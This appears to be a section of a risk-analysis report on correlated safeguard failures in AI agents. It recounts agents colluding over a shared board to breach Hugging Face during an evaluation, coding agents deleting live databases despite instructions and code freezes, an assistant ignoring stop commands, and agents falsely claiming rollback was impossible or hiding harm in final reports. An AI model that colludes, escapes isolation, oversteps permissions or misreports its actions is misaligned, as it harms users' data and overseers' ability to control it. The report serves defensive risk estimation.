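In the cases above, each agent worked alone. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the same attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet.

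The fullest outside account is by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face describes more than 17,000 recorded events and says the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials. It found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

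Many of the agents shared three conditions. First, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, so thousands of agents probably had impossible tasks. Second, all the agents installed software through the same internal service, which some of them turned into the message board. Third, about 95% of the agents ran on the same experimental model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

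The board then made the agents' actions depend directly on one another. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them took part, so an agent on the board was at least 25 times as likely to take part as an average agent. However, the agents that found the board had often already been looking for a way to cheat.

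An agent's caution could fail because of what another agent wrote. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the board and still refused to take part.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This is the argument that harm is rare because many things must go wrong at once. But the first two conditions were built into the evaluation, since its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents had budgets that lasted for days. Those conditions also led to the third, because a persistent agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for help and the time to find it.

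Messages between agents weren't rare either. Agents had improvised a message board during training in May and were using one again in June. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the software service in early July, then restarted the evaluations on July 7. A new board appeared the next day. OpenAI's description still fits the scale of the intrusion, since the earlier boards didn't lead to one this large.

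A single decision about how to run the test also removed several safeguards together. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the system prompts, classifiers and automatic reviews it uses in its products. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning didn't cover this evaluation either. In a later test, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as 100-fold or more with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, which is good evidence that layers of protection can work.

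The outside investigation also had a shared weakness, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They checked what they could by hand, found errors, and said they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

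### Why unsolved tasks dominated the board

According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. Bouke calculates from this that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one of the 700 others. If agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and 7 of the 700 others (1%). The ratio is the same whatever the total number of tasks discussed.

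The 47 is a per-task figure, so longer runs could explain much of it. Suppose each attempt carries a 0.1% chance that the agent turns to the board. On a solvable task, the agent also has a 5% chance of finishing at each attempt, so it turns to the board in about 2% of runs. On an impossible task with a budget of 500 attempts, it does so in 39% of runs. That is about 20 times as often, even though the chance at each attempt is the same.

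Other evidence suggests that the length of the runs mattered. OpenAI found that agents used the board more at higher reasoning-effort settings. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest settings and about 7% at the highest. An estimate based on short or easy tasks would have missed nearly all of this participation.

### Rebuilding the first step

Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation in ROGUE-AI, their project to recreate incidents with and without the suspected cause. They ran 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. Half of them couldn't finish their task because another agent had the key they needed. A configuration file listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it.

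Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request on the board, the first within about a minute, and all 35 read other agents' posts. In a control, the board was still running, but the same line of the file listed a read-only copy of some data instead, and none of the 70 agents posted. Agents posted only when the file listed the board, which suggests that an operator can prevent some of this coordination by not showing agents a shared service they don't need.

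A written rule didn't have the same effect. In another version, the instructions forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Unlike the first version, this one also mentioned scoring, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the rule encouraged posting.

The rebuild covers only the first step, in which stuck agents ask each other for help. No agent got its key this way, because none of the agents holding keys opened the board, and the experiment didn't include an attack. The comparison is also less certain than 70 agents on each side would suggest. Wang and colleagues used a statistical test that treats every agent as a separate observation, but agents in the same run read the same posts and could influence each other.

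### Fewer mishaps, but larger ones

The usual calculation for many agents assumes that they fail independently. If each of N agents has a chance F of causing an out-of-scope effect, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − F)^N

If the agents' failures are dependent, Bouke notes, the chance that at least one of N agents fails can be anywhere from F, the chance for each agent, to N × F, capped at 100%. It is lowest when all the agents fail on the same occasions and highest when their failures overlap as little as possible. For 1,000 agents with a 0.1% chance each, the range is 0.1% to 100%.

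The average number of agents that fail is N × F in every case. In this example, that is one agent per batch of 1,000. Dependence changes only how the failures are spread across batches.

| How failures are related | Batches with any failure | Average number of agents failing in those batches |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in one batch | 100% | 1 |
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| A shared cause in 1% of batches affects 10% of their agents | 1% | 100 |
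| All agents fail or none do | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A shared cause therefore makes mishaps fewer but larger. It also makes a good safety record less informative, because each batch counts as only one observation. Suppose a company has run 100 such batches, or 100,000 agents, without a failure. At these rates, that record would be practically impossible if failures were independent. It would occur 37% of the time with the shared cause in the third row, and 90% of the time if all the agents in a batch failed together.

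Failures that happen together can do less total harm than failures that happen separately. If 100 agents can all delete the same database, the company loses it once if they all fail on the same day, but could lose it 100 times if they fail on different days. But if each agent works for a different customer, 100 simultaneous losses could overwhelm the staff who restore the data. The Hugging Face case was worse still, because the agents combined their work and got further than Wijk and colleagues think a single agent could have.

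The table also assumes that F stays the same, which is unlikely when agents share what they find. If 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a gap in the sandbox, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If that agent posts the method where the others can read it, all 1,000 can use it, and the average agent's chance of getting through could rise from 0.1% to as much as 63%. Bouke treats the idea that sharing works like a larger common budget as a hypothesis to test, since messages could also help agents finish their tasks properly or persuade them to stop.

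Dependence helps an operator in one way, because the first failure is a warning about the rest. If failures were independent, stopping every other agent after one alarm would achieve little. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Stopping the whole evaluation at that point would have prevented the intrusion, but stopping only the agent that set off the alarm would have left hundreds of others on the board.

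## Reading real incidents as chains of conditions

Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test, the five accidents in this section happened while people were using agents for ordinary work, and none involved an attacker. For each accident, we can ask which conditions the harm required, what caused each one, and which of them shared a cause. Some conditions occur together because of how a system is designed, as when a provider keeps backups on the same disk as the data, while others coincide by chance.

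### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts the database. Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, requires a token for such requests. The agent looked for one, found it in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request.

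| What had to be true | What made it true | Whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume with live data | It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent's |
| A token lay within reach | PocketOS had stored it for managing web domains | PocketOS's |
| The token could delete live data | It covered the whole Railway account | Disputed |
| Nobody had to confirm the deletion | The API ran any request with a valid token | Railway's |
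| Nobody could undo the deletion | The API deleted volumes immediately | Railway's |
| The backups went too | Deleting a volume also deleted its backups | Railway's |
| PocketOS had no other recent copy | Its last one was three months old | PocketOS's |

Three of these conditions come from the way Railway built its service. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out requests without a confirmation step. A person who made the same deletion in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. These conditions already held for every customer who relied on volume backups, so they didn't come together by bad luck that Friday.

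Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, which would make the token's power another fixed feature of the service. Abdelwahab says customers could choose narrower tokens, but admits that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". If Abdelwahab is right, the token's power varied between customers, and those who picked the broadest one may have been less careful in other ways too.

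Suppose someone had listed the seven conditions in advance and given each a 10% chance. Multiplying them gives 1 in 10 million. But for a Railway customer with an account-wide token, four of the seven were already certain, which leaves three factors of 10%, or 1 in 1,000. The 10% figures are invented, but treating those four conditions as uncertain makes the estimate 10,000 times too low for this customer.

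The other three may not be independent either. PocketOS may have kept no recent copy elsewhere because it thought Railway's backups were enough. The agent searched for a token because it had already decided to delete something. But nothing in Crane's account connects the credential mismatch with the age of the outside backup, so their occurring together looks like coincidence.

Crane counts two more safeguards, Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, and says both "failed simultaneously". But both were text read by the same model, so a single lapse could make both fail. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards covered only destructive Git commands, so it didn't literally forbid deleting a volume.

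When Crane wrote his post, he believed that three months of reservations were gone. His customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored it within 30 minutes of learning about the problem. Railway had kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

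PocketOS doesn't count if the harm is "the agent deletes live data beyond recovery", as in the four-condition example, because the last safeguard worked, although the customer had no way of knowing that for about two days. It clearly does count if the harm is defined more broadly as "the agent deletes live data and disrupts the business".

Railway then changed the API so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours, and also delayed the deletion of backups. Because all its customers shared these two conditions, Railway could remove them for everyone at once.

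Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another Railway customer deleted a live database with the same kind of request. In a help-forum post, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

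This supports Amazon's argument about Kiro that a person can make the same mistake. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, as Abdelwahab says, this customer's data may have been recoverable too. Crane's post got more than 6.8 million views and the chief executive's attention, but a backup that support staff don't offer does little to protect an ordinary customer.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains how Claude Code deleted its course platform on February 26, 2026, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and scores.

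Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, called the state file. The accident took several steps:

- Grigorev added a new website to the Terraform set-up that already ran the course platform. This saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and Claude had advised against it.
- He had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found nothing on its list and began creating everything again.
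- He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and asked it to delete only the duplicates.
- Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform.
- The agent then switched from deleting items individually to "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev saw the message, thought it sounded logical and let it continue.

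The automatic backups disappeared with the database, as seems to have happened at PocketOS. Two earlier decisions explain most of the other conditions. The first was to run the new site and the course platform on one set-up, so a cleanup of one could reach the other. The second was to keep the state file on a single laptop, so changing computers led to both the duplicates and the mix-up with the old file.

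Human review worked once in this chain, when Grigorev caught the first mistake. But stopping halfway left duplicates, and cleaning them up led to the deletion. Multiplying failure rates doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that a safeguard ends the danger when it works.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, sums up the cause as a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That is a fair summary, but a list of conditions based on it would omit the swapped state file and the choice of a much broader command.

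AWS found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it after about 24 hours. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says the accident was his fault. He now keeps the state file in shared storage and some backups outside Terraform's control, tests every day that a backup can be restored, and runs all Terraform commands himself.

### Replit, OpenClaw and Kiro

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent in July 2025 when the agent deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident for ROGUE-AI. They describe an agent that had the live system's credentials and a task that seemed to need a database change.

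Two of these conditions arose because the development work and the live site shared a database. The agent needed the live credentials to do its job, and any mistake in development reached real data. The freeze was only an instruction, so it left the database shared. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

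The OpenClaw accident is different because the user saw it happening. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run on their own computers and direct through chat messages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a director of alignment at Meta watched OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. She used her phone to send it several commands to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

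She later said she had told the assistant not to act without her approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the assistant summarised the conversation, and the instruction was lost. If she is right, the size of the inbox both removed the approval step and gave the assistant much more to delete. The failed stop commands had a related weakness, because they went through the same chat as the instruction that had already failed.

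The Kiro outage in December 2025 is the hardest of the five to reconstruct. The Standard, carrying a Reuters story about the Financial Times report, says the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon calls it brief and says that no customer contacted the company about it. The accounts also differ on why nobody stopped the agent:

- Wang, Zhu and colleagues say Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a two-person sign-off. On this account, one role gave Kiro the power to delete and also removed the review.
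- The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes operator-level permissions with no mandatory peer review. On this account, there was no sign-off to bypass, and the two gaps could have had separate origins.

Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards, which fits the second account slightly better. But the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether this was one failure or two, so the Kiro incident shouldn't count as a clear example of a shared cause.

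### What a completed chain can prove

In all five accidents, several things went wrong together. If an accident requires four conditions, all four will be present in every accident, whether the conditions are closely linked or completely independent. So we can't conclude from this pattern that safeguards tend to fail together.

In the earlier example of permissive and careful set-ups, the shared cause made mishaps 240 times as frequent, but every report would list the same four failures whether or not they shared a cause.

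A count of mishaps can't show whether the safeguards are linked or the agent is reckless, because either can raise the number. If the agent attempted the deletion in 24% of the sessions where all four conditions hold, instead of 1 in 1,000, independent conditions would produce as many mishaps as the shared cause did. That rate is within the range ROGUE-AI measured with the hazard present.

Set-ups where nothing happened can, because an audit of ordinary sessions shows how often all four conditions hold, even before the first accident.

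Near misses would help too, if companies recorded them. Suppose an agent is equally likely to attempt a deletion whatever the state of the safeguards. If the conditions are independent, then for every attempt that gets past all four safeguards, there are 36 that only one safeguard stops or repairs. With the shared cause, there are fewer than two. A company that has had one disaster should suspect a common cause if it can't find any near misses and would have noticed any that happened.

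Accident reports are much better at revealing links between failures that come from a system's design. One deletion was enough to show that Railway's API could remove a volume and its backups together, because this was a fact about how the service worked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a similar link in Google's Antigravity agent. While clearing a project's cache, the agent deleted a user's whole drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, so the same command caused the loss and removed the usual way to recover from it.

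Explanations that link two failures through people's habits need more caution, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always find something the failures have in common, such as the same founder or the same busy week. Such an explanation deserves more trust if it would also have predicted which other set-ups lack both safeguards.

These cases also provide some evidence for the conjunctive argument. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the surviving backup belonged to another organisation, and the customer's own credentials couldn't access it. This kind of separation makes safeguards independent, and it worked both times. But two famous cases can't show how often it works, particularly since Grigorev had to upgrade his support plan to get a quick answer and Crane had a very large audience.

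### How selection changes what reports show

Many mishaps can happen with some safeguards in place, so reports vary in which safeguards were missing. But how mishaps become public can still make two unrelated conditions look linked in those reports, or hide a real link.

Suppose there are 10,000 mishaps in which an agent damages live data. In 10% of them nobody reviewed the command, and in 10% there was no backup. The table shows two versions. In the first, the gaps are independent, and journalists report 20% of the mishaps with both gaps, since these are the worst, and 1% of the rest. In the second, the gaps are linked, and journalists report 10% of the mishaps with at least one gap and 1 in 170 of the rest.

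| Gaps | No link: all mishaps | No link: reported | Real link: all mishaps | Real link: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review and no backup | 100 | 20 | 500 | 50 |
| No review only | 900 | 9 | 500 | 50 |
| No backup only | 900 | 9 | 500 | 50 |
| Neither gap | 8,100 | 81 | 8,500 | 50 |

In the first version, 69% of the reported mishaps without review also lacked a backup, compared with 10% of those with review, so a reader would see a strong link between missing review and missing backups that doesn't exist. In the second, both figures are 50%, so a reader would miss the real link.

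The odds ratio measures this. It multiplies the number of cases with both gaps by the number with neither, and divides by the product of the two "only" counts. A value of 1 means no link. If s is the share of each group that gets reported, then:

odds ratio in reports = odds ratio in all mishaps × (s for both × s for neither) / (s for no review only × s for no backup only)

The reporting shares change the odds ratio from 1 to 20 in the first version and from 17 to 1 in the second. Correcting the reports would require all four shares, which nobody knows for agent mishaps.

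Whether an incident gets into a catalogue also depends on whether anyone blames the agent. Nolan describes press reports that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting in March 2026. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. A catalogue could include or omit these outages depending on whose account its compilers accept.

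### Two large collections

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those records (24%) involved real harm. This does not mean that agents cause harm 24% of the time, or that three-quarters of agent failures are harmless.

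The 24% mostly reflects who publishes. Across the whole registry, 285 records are researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed weaknesses, and only 5 of these involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and 179 of those involved real harm. A single security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with real harm. Leaving out that website's records raises the share from 24% to 31%, although the agents are the same.

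The registry also provides only weak evidence that permission prompts prevent harm. Real harm appears in 8% of records on agents that need approval and 54% of records on fully autonomous ones, but the two groups contain different mixes of record types. Demonstrations and disclosures make up 23 of the 25 records on agents with approval, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of record types, the shares were 41% and 45%. Even that comparison is weak, because some combinations of agent group and record type contain only one or two records. Approval may still prevent a lot of harm that the registry doesn't capture, since a deletion that a user refuses rarely becomes a public record.

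The registry has little information about the four conditions in this report's example. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources contain no information on what happened to the safeguards, and the agent's tool access is listed as unknown in every record. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, say the registry can't supply failure rates or show how well safeguards work. They recommend using it to find kinds of failure that tests leave out. For example, all 1,054 cases in one well-known test involve an attacker, while the registry includes 92 failures without one.

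Wang, Zhu and colleagues defined agents more broadly, to include chatbots, and gathered 695 incidents from two public repositories. They sorted these into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents, including "no timely intervention", in which the user can see the problem but has no real chance to stop it. Of the 60 incidents of this kind, 54 involved agents working with high autonomy. This fits what happened in nine seconds at PocketOS, but the researchers decline to draw conclusions about how common any breakdown is.

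They also checked what their search had missed. In a random sample of 280 records from the 2,775 they hadn't selected, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those that qualified.

The two repositories overlap surprisingly little. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title, the other had 16, and only six were in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. Their formula gives 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents, compared with the 30 in the two repositories combined. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but famous incidents are more likely to appear in both, so the true number is probably higher. Even that number would include only incidents that somebody made public.

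Individual records can be wrong as well. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Crane had announced the recovery a day earlier. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the Kiro outage at least the second of its kind, but Amazon disputes that count. The ROGUE-AI team corrected 76 of the 253 records in its own catalogue. To find out whether a backup survived, an analyst should look for a later account from the victim or the provider.

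### Who could supply the missing counts

To turn these reports into rates, someone needs to know how many sessions and set-ups there were, and how many had the same gaps but no accident. Most of these figures probably exist, but different companies hold them.

| Missing figure | Who could count it |
|---|---|
| Sessions in each permission mode, and destructive actions that agents attempted in them | Makers of harnesses, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor |
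| Accounts with tokens that can delete live data | Hosting companies, such as Railway and AWS |
| Databases whose only backups disappear with them | Hosting companies |
| Deletions that customers later asked to reverse | Hosting companies |
| Projects in which test work can reach live data | Companies that use agents |
| Destructive actions that a safeguard stopped | All of them |

Counting each condition separately would still not show whether the conditions tend to occur together, and no single company sees a whole set-up. For example, Anthropic may know that a session ran in bypass mode, but whether the database had a backup may be known only to the hosting company. Linking their records would require the customer's consent and some way to match them.

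A voluntary reporting scheme wouldn't solve this by itself. NASA has long collected reports of aviation incidents, but Kumar and colleagues note that it warns users not to estimate from them how often incidents happen overall. Wang, Zhu and colleagues want incident records to include how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint and whether anyone could undo the result. Those fields would make each accident easier to understand, but the records would still cover only accidents.

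Hosting companies are in the best position to start counting, because they can see several of the conditions in the PocketOS chain in their own systems. Before the accident, Railway could have counted the customers who had both an account-wide token and a live database whose volume backups would be deleted along with it. It couldn't have seen whether those customers kept another copy elsewhere, or whether they had left the token where an agent would find it.

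## Making an estimate that can be defended

An estimate is easiest to check when the estimator works in a fixed order and writes down the result of each step.

1. Name the harm, the kind of set-up and the unit.
2. Suppose each condition is false and look for another way to the harm. Drop the conditions that the harm doesn't require, merge any that describe the same fact, and list the other routes.
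3. Look for settings, people and credentials that affect more than one condition. Where they do, sort the set-ups into types.
4. Put the conditions in order and estimate each one given that the earlier ones hold.
5. Mark every number as measured, borrowed from another setting or guessed, and give it a low and a high value.
6. Multiply the low values together, then the high values, and find the number that accounts for most of the gap.
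7. Multiply by exposure, the number of sessions the estimate covers, and compare the prediction with what happened.

### The data-deletion example again

Suppose a company keeps its live database with a cloud host and has ten developers who run Claude Code in manual mode on their own laptops. Together they run 25,000 sessions a year. The harm in question is that an agent deletes live data and nobody can restore it. The company's own counts are invented, but the figures borrowed from elsewhere are real.

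A search of the ten laptops shows that three hold a key that can delete the live database. An agent that can reach such a key can cross from test work to the live system, as one did at PocketOS. Two of the four original conditions, the dangerous credential and the missing separation between test and live systems, are therefore a single condition here, and it holds in 30% of sessions.

The original attempt rate of 1 in 1,000 was also invented. It helps to split that rate into the chance that a task leads the agent to a hazard and the chance that the agent then takes the harmful step. Nobody has measured the first chance. Wang and colleagues measured the second at 18% to 33%, with nobody there to stop the agent.

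| Factor, given the ones above it | Low | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key to live data is within reach | 30% | 30% | Measured on the laptops |
| The task leads the agent to a hazard | 0.01% | 0.1% | Guessed |
| The agent takes the harmful step | 18% | 33% | Borrowed from rebuilt incidents |
| The developer approves it | 83% | 95% | Borrowed from paid testers |
| Nobody can restore the data | 10% | 40% | Low value guessed, high value borrowed |

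The approval figures are the shares of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers missed, one from early in a session and one from after many prompts. The original example assumed 10%.

The 40% comes from Zhong and colleagues. In the cases where they knew the outcome, 23% of victims lost everything affected and 17% lost part of it. These cases suit the estimate because the harm had already got past the other safeguards. But many involve files on a developer's own machine, and people are more likely to report bad losses, so 40% is better used as a high estimate than a central one.

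The result is between 1 in 2.2 million and 1 in 27,000 per session. For this company, that means between one permanent loss about every 90 years and roughly one a year. The original estimate of 1 in 10 million would have meant one every 400 years.

The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 84. The guess about hazardous tasks accounts for a factor of ten, the backups for a factor of four, and everything else together for about two. The company should therefore search its session logs for tasks that touched live data, and try to restore a backup. A better study of reviewers would hardly change the estimate. Combining all the low values is extreme if their errors are unrelated, but the errors may be related, because someone who is optimistic about one safeguard is often optimistic about the rest.

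The company should also check who owns the three laptops with reachable keys. Suppose it makes auto mode the default, with a classifier that misses 11% of dangerous commands. If everyone uses it, a reachable key and a missed command coincide in 3.3% of sessions, down from 26%. But Anthropic did not change the setting for people who had pinned a different default. If the three developers with keys stay in bypass mode, where every dangerous command gets through, the figure is 30%. The company would find in a survey of all its developers that about 38% of dangerous commands get through. Multiplying that by the 30% of sessions with a reachable key would give 11%, well below the correct figure.

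### Comparing the prediction with what happened

This company can learn little from a year without a permanent loss, because even the high estimate gives a 39% chance of one. It can learn sooner by counting events at earlier stages. Without the last factor, the high estimate predicts 2.4 deletions of live data a year, including those that someone later reverses. If that estimate were right, the chance of two years with no deletions would be less than 1%, so after two such years the company could discard it.

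The count should come from the database's own logs, because an agent may not report harm and users may not notice it. Wang and colleagues found that in 77 of the 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied it. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 10% of users noticed only later and 8% remained unaware.

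The same check works on a larger scale, though less precisely. If a million developers each ran 2,500 sessions a year, a rate of 1 in 10 million would produce 250 permanent losses. The rate from the example of permissive and careful set-ups, which combined a 2.4% joint probability with an attempt rate of 1 in 1,000, would produce 60,000. Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains 32 real-world incidents of data loss over 22 months, or about 17 a year, and victims recovered the data in some of them.

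For the smaller prediction to be right, about 1 loss in 14 would have to reach the catalogue, compared with about 1 in 3,400 for the larger one. Hosting companies would probably notice 60,000 permanent losses a year, so the larger prediction looks too high. Perhaps agents attempt deletions less often than the example assumes, or permissive set-ups are less common. Even if the larger prediction is too high, that doesn't confirm the rate of 1 in 10 million, because nobody knows what share of losses becomes public.

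### When nothing has gone wrong yet

If each session independently has a probability p of a mishap, the chance of no mishaps in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this limit, at least one mishap would have occurred more than 95% of the time. The rule gives a limit of 20% for 15 clean sessions and 10% for 30. Wang and colleagues use a slightly different formula and get about 20% and 11%. After a single mishap, the limit is about 4.7/n.

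A clean year at the ten-developer company gives an upper limit of 1 in 8,300 sessions, which is too high to rule out even the high estimate of 1 in 27,000. Ruling out that estimate would take about 80,000 clean sessions, or a little over three years, and the company would have changed models several times by then.

The rule also fails when sessions resemble each other. If 40 companies each run 1,000 sessions without a mishap, treating all 40,000 sessions as independent gives an upper limit on the mishap rate of about 1 in 13,000. But if 5% of companies have a dangerous set-up, where 1% of sessions end in a mishap, and the others have no risk, the true average rate is 1 in 2,000, nearly seven times the supposed limit. There is still a 13% chance that none of the 40 companies has the dangerous set-up, in which case the record would be clean.

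Wang and colleagues saw this kind of clustering when they reran 15 replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. All the replications that had caused harm before did so again, and the rest remained harmless. Running more sessions in the same set-up therefore soon stops adding information about other set-ups. An analyst with data from 40 companies should also apply the rule to the number of companies. The limit is then 3/40, so up to 7.5% of companies could have a set-up that almost always fails within 1,000 sessions.

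### Choosing another safeguard

The table shows how often all the conditions for a mishap would hold if the operator of the permissive and careful set-ups made only one improvement.

| Change | All conditions hold |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Fifth safeguard that fails 70% of the time in permissive set-ups and 3.3% in careful ones | 1.7% |
| Half of the permissive set-ups become careful | 1.2% |
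| Fifth safeguard that fails 30% of the time everywhere | 0.72% |
| Fifth safeguard that fails 10% of the time everywhere | 0.24% |

The safeguards in the first and last of the four changes both fail in 10% of sessions on average. They would look equally good in a test on a random sample of sessions, but one cuts the risk by 30% and the other by 90%. Even a safeguard that fails three times as often on average is a better choice than the weaker of these two if its failures are unrelated to the set-up.

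A buyer should therefore ask how often a safeguard fails on machines where the other safeguards are already missing. An optional setting will probably fail often on those machines, because the people who turned off the prompts can turn it off too. A delay that the hosting company imposes on every deletion should work about equally well for careless and careful customers.

### Measures that remove a shared cause

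Separating test work from live data has the clearest experimental support, since it prevented every loss in the Replit controls. Offering a safe route helps much less. Wang and colleagues studied rebuilds that included a safe route, such as a separate command for running the tests on a temporary database. Agents still caused harm in 67% to 100% of sessions, or 17% to 60% when the task named the safe route. These were the rebuilds where each model had done worst, so the percentages overstate the risk in ordinary work, but they are still a good reason to make the safe route the default.

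Limited credentials also seem to help. In the same project, the five models caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions (3.6%) under a group of checks that included narrow-purpose credentials, lists of permitted actions and spending caps. The total doesn't show how much the credentials contributed. Attacks adapted to the checks raised the rate to 28%. Accidents aren't designed to get past the checks, although a persistent agent may try several routes.

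A saved approval can also be a shared cause, because it may still apply after the approved tool changes. In a reconstruction of one such attack, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the harness checked a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every call.

There is less evidence for backups that the agent can't reach. Copies outside the customer's control saved the data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but nobody seems to have measured how often such copies work. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, applies the same principle to files by preventing the agent from making its own changes permanent.

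More data supports safer defaults, though most of it comes from the vendor. Anthropic found less unintended harm at every level of severity in flagged auto mode sessions than in manual ones. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. The classifier has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, though some of those actions may have been harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

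Safeguards can also reduce how much work an agent finishes, which affects whether people keep them. GPT-5.6-luna finished 26% of its tasks when a simulated user had to confirm each action, compared with 40% without any defence. A team that loses that much work may turn the confirmation off during a busy week, when other safeguards are also likely to lapse.

### When a very small answer is right

In the careful set-ups, each of the four conditions holds in 3.3% of sessions, and multiplying gives about 1 in 800,000. That is correct if nothing removes the safeguards together. Let c be the chance of an event that does. Then:

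P(all safeguards fail) = c + (1 − c) × P(all fail separately)

Suppose that in 1 session in 10,000, someone fixing an outage logs in as an administrator, turns off the prompts and works on the live system with a key that can also delete the backups. The joint probability is then slightly above 1 in 10,000, about 80 times the product of the separate probabilities. Improving each safeguard would barely lower the joint probability. Anyone who defends a very small estimate has to show that such events are even rarer, or that they leave at least one safeguard working.

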